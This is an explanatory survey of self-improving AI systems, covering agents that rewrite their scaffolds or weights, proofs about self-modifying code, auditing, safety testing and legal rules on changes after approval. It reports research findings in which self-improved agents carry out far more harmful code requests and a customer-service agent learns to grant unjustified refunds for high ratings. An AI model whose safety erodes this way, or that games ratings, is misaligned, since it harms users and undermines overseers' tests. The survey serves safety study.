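The method beat earlier self-improving coding agents on the coding benchmarks SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less computing time. When run on GPT-5, one of its agents, developed with the small model GPT-5-mini, matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite.

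The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed routine to turn an agent's test logs into an instruction for the next edit. In Hyperagents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved this routine into the program the agent can edit. They point out that the older design worked because self-editing is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself, whereas one that learns to write better poetry may not.

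Hyperagents improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, although their designers had not tailored them to coding. They outperformed the older system at predicting which papers reviewers would accept and at designing rewards for robots. The researchers then had agents developed on those two tasks build graders for solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing improved versions, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes edits.

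That experiment is better evidence of learning how to improve than a rising score is, because a score could rise entirely through better task-solving. Still, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement. The method also depends on a capable model. In tests for *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, three open-weight models running Hyperagents, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

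*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search in which the evaluators can change as well as the agents they score. The search is divided into epochs. The evaluators stay the same within an epoch, so that agents can be compared fairly, and may change between epochs. Where there is ground truth, such as whether a program passes its tests, the changing evaluator adds a second signal. Coding agents developed this way beat a baseline called HGM-H on both coding benchmarks.

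The approach also allows work on tasks that no fixed benchmark can score directly, such as writing papers and proofs. These tasks carry more risk because scores from different epochs may not be comparable. If the writers and evaluators came to share a mistaken idea of a good paper, the scores alone would not reveal the mistake.

Live-SWE-Agent also departs from the loop by changing its scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a task. It therefore uses an edited tool immediately, without first comparing the old and new versions on a benchmark.

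### Models that write their own training data

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), published by MIT researchers in 2025, changes a model's weights through ordinary training on data that the model itself writes. Given a passage of text, the model produces a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage, and may also choose settings such as the learning rate. The system then trains the model on the self-edit.

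*MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes how a model learns to write useful self-edits. The model writes several, and the system tests the model's performance after training on each. The model then trains on the self-edits that helped, which makes it more likely to write similar ones in future.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights had to answer questions about passages it could no longer see. It answered about 33 per cent correctly before any training on the passages, and training on the original text barely helped. Training on SEAL's notes worked better and, according to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025), also beat training on data written by the larger model GPT-4.1.

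The gains did not accumulate reliably. When the researchers applied one self-edit after another, the model became much worse at earlier tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An edit to a scaffold usually leaves the rest of the code unchanged, but training on a new passage can change weights that the model also needs for earlier passages.

### Editing weights as numbers

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a language model could read the weights of a small network as numbers and change them without training, a method they called weight-space programming. In their best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion weights. GPT-6 Astra could run the smaller model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

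*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes a small model that often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. GPT-6 Astra traced the repetition to a single direction in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers passed between layers. It then reduced how much two layers write in that direction.

If *W* is a matrix through which a layer writes and *u* is a direction of length 1, the edit replaces *W* with

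*W* − α*uu*ᵀ*W*,

where α is the share to remove. Suppose a matrix would write (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0). With α = 1 it writes (0, 4), and with α = 0.05 it writes (2.85, 4).

GPT-6 Astra changed only 0.016 per cent of another model's weights. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93.0 to 33.1 per cent, and the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. This was not self-modification, since GPT-6 Astra's own weights stayed the same.

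Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and got a larger gain, from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent, with a different edit. Claude's edit made the small model choose its next token more randomly and changed how likely it was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21 per cent. When Kundu tried the same procedure on a model that rarely repeats itself, no edit helped. The edits therefore seem to have let the Qwen model finish calculations it could already do. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues agree in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), and cite a critique that found the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

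Frontier models can also write the weights of a small network from scratch, but so far this works best for tasks that a short program can solve. Goworek and colleagues examined a network that GPT-6 Astra had written to play the computer game Breakout. Working only from the weights and a description of the game, two models translated the network back into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested.

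No such simple program exists for recognising handwritten digits. On that task, GPT-6 Astra's networks were right about 50 per cent of the time. A simple method that compares each image with an average of each digit was right 82 per cent of the time, and a trained network of the same shape was right 97 per cent of the time. Goworek and colleagues add that running a frontier model to write weights may cost more than ordinary training, which would weaken the case for using it in recursive self-improvement.

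### Models that edit their own weights

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights. The model receives a catalogue of its weight matrices and other groups of weights, picks one or two, and then receives some of their values and statistics. It proposes a simple change, such as multiplying a block of numbers by 2. A fixed outer program tests the change on two batches of practice questions and keeps it if the model solves enough additional questions overall and does no worse on either batch. If the change is kept, the edited model both answers the questions and proposes the next edit.

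In selected runs, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 11.8 to as much as 62.2 per cent, and accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 7.0 to as much as 32.2 per cent. One edit in these runs changed only 16 numbers and raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 24.2 per cent. In runs that the researchers had picked in advance, the average gains were 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH-500.

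The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69 per cent were invalid, and the outer program kept only 12 per cent of the rest, or about one in 27 of all proposals. The first layer received 62 per cent of the valid edits when the catalogue listed the layers in order, but only 2.9 per cent when the order was random. Its explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," a sentence copied from the answer to a practice question.

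Ling and colleagues therefore replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. On GSM8K, random edits reached 32.8 per cent at best, compared with 31.9 per cent for self-editing under the same conditions. On MATH-500, random edits with the same budget achieved nothing, while self-editing reached 17.3 per cent. The model's proposals were therefore better than chance only on MATH-500, and the outer program's selection accounted for much of the improvement.

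In another comparison, more relevant to recursive self-improvement, the researchers kept the original model as the editor throughout and applied its edits only to the copy that answered questions. On average, the results were about the same as when the updated model did the editing, so becoming better at mathematics had not made the model clearly better at editing itself.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights inspect and edit a copy of those weights with Python. In each session, the model could also run itself up to 20 times, either to compare the old and new versions on the same practice problems or to read its own hidden states. The software blocked every form of ordinary training.

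In one session, the model found that 80.5 per cent of its practice answers had hit the length limit, but that 96 per cent of the finished ones were correct. It first edited late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but this made its test results worse. It then averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers at layer 8, and removed 5 per cent of the direction between the two averages there. On 490 new problems with a longer limit, its accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

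Fan and colleagues then added a check on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. After seeing the result, the model decided whether to submit its edit. It submitted the edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew it in the other five. Two of the submitted edits clearly improved accuracy on the new problems, by 4.0 and 6.6 points. The better one raised accuracy to 63.8 per cent by adding 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text. The setting affects how fast the layer discards old information, which Ling and colleagues' best edits also changed.

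Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, with the original model as the editor, and a submitted edit replaced the previous one. So although the paper describes accuracy as only rising over the sessions, the edits did not build on one another. If the sessions shared nothing else, three independent results would come in rising order by chance one time in six. Nobody has yet shown that the edited 27-billion-weight model is a better editor.

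In a separate test, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model, and the copy could then solve nothing. The undamaged model had to repair the copy without seeing the original weights. It found that the matrix contained a value 1,397 times the typical size, and capped extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent before the damage. Capping values only in the damaged matrix would have restored accuracy to 55.0 per cent, so the changes to the other matrices did some harm.

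Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, because smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise, which ruined its performance, and then withdrew the changes. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. But these results come from one session per size, and Ling and colleagues' much smaller model improved when a separate program chose which edits to keep. Scale may matter most for judging edits, since the smaller models in Fan and colleagues' study persisted with changes that the models' own tests showed to be harmful.

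Most of the reported gains from editing language models' weights come from getting a model to stop and answer. These gains are real, but it is unclear whether such edits could give a model knowledge or skills it lacks.

### What each system leaves fixed

Laboratories also use AI models to write training code and run experiments for their successors. This is not self-modification, because the model doing the work stays the same and the successor is a separate model that people decide to train and release. It may still speed up AI development far more than any of the systems above. The distinction would be less clear for an agent that could rewrite its own training script and switch to the resulting model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left that step to future work because training a large model takes so much computing power.

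| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that improves other programs | The language model and the measure of improvement |
| Gödel Agent | Its own code, while it runs | The language model |
| SICA | Its entire code base | The language model, the benchmarks and the rule that the best version makes the next edit |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Its scaffold, especially its tools, during a task | The language model |
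| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools and ways of working | The language model, the benchmarks, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the routine that writes instructions |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The benchmarks and the method of rating agents by their descendants |
| Hyperagents (main experiments) | The code that solves tasks and the code that proposes edits | The language model, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing parents |
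| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents and, between epochs, their evaluators | The evaluators within each epoch, and ground truth where it exists |
| SEAL | Its weights, by training on data it writes | The training method and the test that decides which data helped |
| GPT-6 Astra in the MIT experiment | Another model's weights | Its own weights |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B in Ling and colleagues' experiments | Its own weights, including those it uses to propose edits | The permitted kinds of edit and the program that tests and keeps them |
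| Qwen3.5-27B in Fan and colleagues' experiments | A copy of its own weights | The weights of the model doing the editing, the copy's input and output layers, and the final check |

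## Testing and certifying a system that keeps changing

A test result applies to the version tested. If a coding agent refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests on Monday and rewrites its prompts on Tuesday, Monday's result holds for Tuesday's agent only if the rewrite doesn't affect refusals. Engineers can prove that every permitted change to some self-modifying programs preserves the property they care about, but they mostly have to retest systems built on language models.

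### Proofs about code that rewrites itself

Program verification usually assumes that code stays the same once it is in memory. A typical proof attaches a statement to each point in the program, such as "*x* is 5 here", and checks that each instruction leads from one true statement to the next. Consider a program with four lines:

1. Set *x* to 5.
2. Replace line 3 with "add 1 to *x*".
3. Set *x* to 0.
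4. Stop.

Anyone who relies on the original listing will "prove" that *x* ends at 0, but it ends at 6.

Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg repaired the theory in 2007 by treating code as ordinary data. The statement after line 2 then includes both the value of *x*, which is 5, and the instruction in line 3, which is "add 1 to *x*". The proof uses this instruction instead of the one in the original listing, and gives the correct result, 6.

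*Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) applies the same idea to a compiler that translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Each branch in the machine code starts as a call to the translator. The first time the program takes that branch, the translator produces the destination code if it does not exist yet, then replaces the call with a direct jump. The final machine code therefore depends on the input.

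Myreen proved that three things stay true as the code rewrites itself: all the machine code produced so far is a correct translation, every branch either calls the translator or jumps to correct code, and the translator is still in memory. Since each rewrite preserves these facts, a single proof covers every version the code can reach.

The proof also had to cover the hardware. A processor keeps copies of some instructions in a cache, so it may run an old instruction after the program has overwritten it in memory. Cai and colleagues' method did not account for this. The proof scripts for Myreen's compiler took 2,550 lines, even though its input language had only eight instructions. That was about twice as many lines as for a simpler compiler that translated everything before running it.

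Later work has automated part of the task. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser, itself proved correct, that extracts memory safety properties from several of Cai and colleagues' examples. In *Smocq*, Buzzetti (2026) extends these proofs to real code that changes parts of its own instructions. The examples are still only a toy program and a sketch for a hot patcher, which updates software without stopping it.

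None of this applies to learned weights, although weights are already data. Myreen's proof works because the input program determines exactly what the machine code should do. Nobody has a comparable specification for "refuses harmful requests", and engineers generally cannot check a block of weights separately, the way they can check a translated instruction. They can prove that their software multiplies the weight matrices correctly, but that proof holds whether or not the model refuses such requests. They could prove more about a scaffold, for example that it never deletes a file without asking, whatever the model outputs.

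Knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms might still apply after the model changes, even without a proof that it does. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how the language model Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. They found that largely the same circuit did this in several versions of the model that had received further training. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one skill, and the researchers had to examine the new versions to learn that the circuit had persisted.

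### Frozen weights and a growing scaffold

An auditor might treat an agent as unchanged for as long as its weights are frozen. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that this check is incomplete. Their argument starts with an agent that revises its work in rounds. If quality lies between 0 and 1, and round *t* raises it by at least η*ₜ* on average, then

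η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − initial quality.

An agent that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so at most six rounds can have a guaranteed gain of 0.1 or more. The guaranteed gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If the agent's maximum quality is some lower number *B*, the same bound holds with *B* in place of 1.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues link this ceiling to the set of edits the agent can reach. An agent with a fixed set levels off, but the set may grow even while the weights stay the same. In their example, an unreliable test keeps an agent from telling whether its patches work. The agent writes and saves a script that runs the test in isolation, so later rounds can check patches that earlier rounds could not.

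They make two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable edits without any change to the weights.
- For any given weights, there is a maximum quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

Under these assumptions, an agent with frozen weights eventually reaches a ceiling, but its behaviour may not be steady before then. It might level off at 0.5 and then jump to 0.7 after building a new tool. Nobody has measured whether either assumption holds for real agents. The overall ceiling also disappears if the scaffold can change the weights, as in SEAL, where the model writes its own training data.

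If quality can never exceed 1, gains must shrink in the long run, whether or not the set of edits keeps growing. The argument therefore gives auditors a reason to look for sudden jumps after scaffold changes, but not to expect runaway improvement on a bounded score.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues, with three kinds of feedback and five repetitions, for a total of 1,650 runs. The average gain per round fell from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker model and from 0.156 to 0.029 for the stronger one. The loop stopped once a task passed, so solved tasks counted as zero gain and the remaining ones were harder, which more simply explains part of the decline. The experiment also could not test the first assumption because it did not vary the agent's tools.

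The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of changed code tended to fall from one commit to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before the company used AI tools showed a similar pattern. Programmers often make large changes first and polish afterwards, so the pattern does not show that a fixed set of edits caused the decline.

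Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that could settle the matter, but say they did not run it. Researchers would give one fixed model four scaffolds in turn: no tools, the ability to run tests, the ability to search code as well, and the ability to write tools and keep them. For each scaffold, they would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If richer scaffolds did not raise this number, an audit of the model alone would have missed nothing on those tasks.

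The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains with a frozen model are some evidence that test results for a self-modifying system can go out of date, since a test with its first scaffold would have badly underestimated its performance with the last one. The higher scores do not show that the agent can solve tasks that were previously out of reach, but that may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know what it will do in future.

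### What happens to safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after they improved themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench and wrote down strategies from its experience. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these strategies in its prompt. In another, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, using the agent's results on programming exercises.

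| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Both repairs were extra instructions. One told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, and the other told the workflow to consider safety when combining answers. Both helped, but neither restored the original level of safety.

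The improved workflow produces three answers independently and then combines them. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favour a more detailed answer that was also more harmful, even though the workflow looks harmless. In one case it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. The search had scored workflows by whether they solved the exercises, so it did not reward refusals.

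The memory result is harder to interpret. Comparing an agent with memories to one without does not show whether the lessons themselves reduced refusals or whether any long passage about solving coding problems would have had a similar effect. Either way, people would use the agent with memories, and its refusal rate was much lower.

Shao and colleagues also followed models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves. The models gradually became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent with a growing memory could change much more abruptly. The researchers tested one such agent every ten rounds in a simulated customer-service job, and it seemed stable until round 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, although nobody had changed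 its code or weights.

Tools can also become unsafe when an agent reuses them. An agent might write a tool that unpacks archives, use it successfully on a harmless file, and later apply it to an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. In 25 pairs of tasks like this, eight leading models behaved unsafely on the second task 65.5 per cent of the time on average. This result shows that success on one task is weak evidence that a tool is safe for the next, but it does not measure a decline, because there was no earlier version to compare.

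### When the old test is the problem

A program can also become unsafe because its surroundings have changed. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with programs that correctly checked permission before every protected action, and had language models make them more efficient. One obvious way to do this is to store the result of a check and repeat the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes, and programs that did this passed every test.

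The researchers then added a rule that let permission depend on a grant held elsewhere, so someone could withdraw permission without changing the version number on the user's token. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now acted without permission. The original programs still worked correctly because they did not use the shortcut.

In a further experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues connected this task to the archive and selection methods of existing self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the system chose programs by their old scores, it kept running unsafe ones in 22 of 48 separate histories, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. When it rescored programs with the current tests, it chose correct ones in all 48.

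The updated tests still had gaps. Three of these 48 programs acted without permission on separate tests that combined events in new ways. Re-testing can remove an outdated result but will miss any failure that the new tests do not cover.

Which programs the system retests also matters. In a comparison of 72 histories, retesting only the program to be edited next left 22 unsafe programs running. Retesting the program about to run reduced this number to zero on the main tests.

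Another failure occurs when every version fails the test, including the current one. A system whose rule is to keep the current version when it rejects all the new ones may then keep a version that has failed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached this situation 14 times in total. Each time, keeping the current program left it unsafe, and returning to the original restored safety. This result is almost inevitable because the original was correct, but a designer could easily write the rule without considering this case.

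A correct earlier version can also help with repairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave three weaker models 42 failed programs. After six rounds of edits, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models worked from the failed version, compared with one when they worked from the original. The benefit varied between models, and one repaired its programs either way.

Self-improvement was still beneficial with these precautions. In the main experiment, systems that fully tested each version, or returned to an earlier one that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs and cut service costs by more than 43 per cent on average. This figure excludes the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if a program runs only a few times. The experiments also assume a correct starting program and a precise statement of what is permitted, and engineers have neither for many real agents. If no version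 passes, the remaining option is to pause the system until one does.

### Recording changes and deciding when to test

Testers can attach a result to a version of a system only if they know which version they tested. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes that any self-improving system keep a signed log to which entries can be added but never altered. The log would contain every intermediate set of weights, every change the system made to its own training code and every dataset it created for itself. In a common design for such logs, each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

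The log must be outside the agent's control, because an agent that holds the signing key could write a false history from the beginning. An accurate log lets investigators find the change that came before a failure and restore an earlier version, but it cannot show that a change was safe. For an agent like the one in the refund example, the log would also have to include the agent's memory.

Investigators may also want to rerun the old version and get the same answers. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when the software always picks the most likely next token, because the order of some calculations depends on how many requests the computer processes together. Hatta cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that removed this variation and produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model. The first implementation reduced the number of requests the computer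 could handle by about 61.5 per cent, and later work cut the loss to about 34 per cent.

Hatta also wants every self-modification to keep the system verifiable, but describes this as an open research problem. The problem resembles the tiling problem, since each version would have to produce a successor that can also be verified.

A log is more useful if its entries can trigger new tests. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the leading laboratories already use good scaffolds when they test models for dangerous abilities, but mostly schedule these assessments around training. Google DeepMind's framework refers to the end of a post-training run, and Anthropic's to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. An agent that rewrites its tools between assessments may not trigger a new assessment. OpenAI's framework also covers agentic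 systems that substantially extend what AI can do, but somebody has to judge when a system does so.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the scaffold is expanding. A full assessment after every edit would be impractical for an agent that writes several tools an hour. It might be more practical to run a short set of safety tests after each edit, and a full assessment when the agent gains a new permission or a new kind of tool. The refund example suggests scheduling tests for memory too, although a test every ten rounds would still have missed the moment the agent changed.

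### Legal rules on changes after approval

The same problem arises in product safety law when an approved product changes. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show that the systems meet its requirements before selling them. Providers must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that they did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

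The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the original assessment. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most listed uses, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

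The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. If the agency approves the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks.

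For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that detects strokes so that it also works with images from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the data, the tests and the accuracy the new version must reach. The company could then release a version that passes, but it could not use the plan to make the program diagnose a different disease.

Both systems let an approval cover future versions if someone has described and assessed the changes in advance. Myreen's proof does something similar for machine code, and the Two-Gate rule does it for a learner's hypothesis class. This approach is poorly suited to an agent that may rewrite any part of its program. Its provider could promise to accept only edits that pass a fixed set of tests, but that would describe how changes are approved without describing the changes. Under the FDA guidance, planned modifications should be specific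 and the manufacturer should be able to test them, so such an open-ended plan would probably not be enough.

Many self-editing agents also fall outside these rules. The FDA's change control plans apply only to medical devices, and a general coding agent is not in itself on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but these again focus on training. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Rewriting a scaffold involves no training, so it would not reach this threshold however much it changed what the agent could do.
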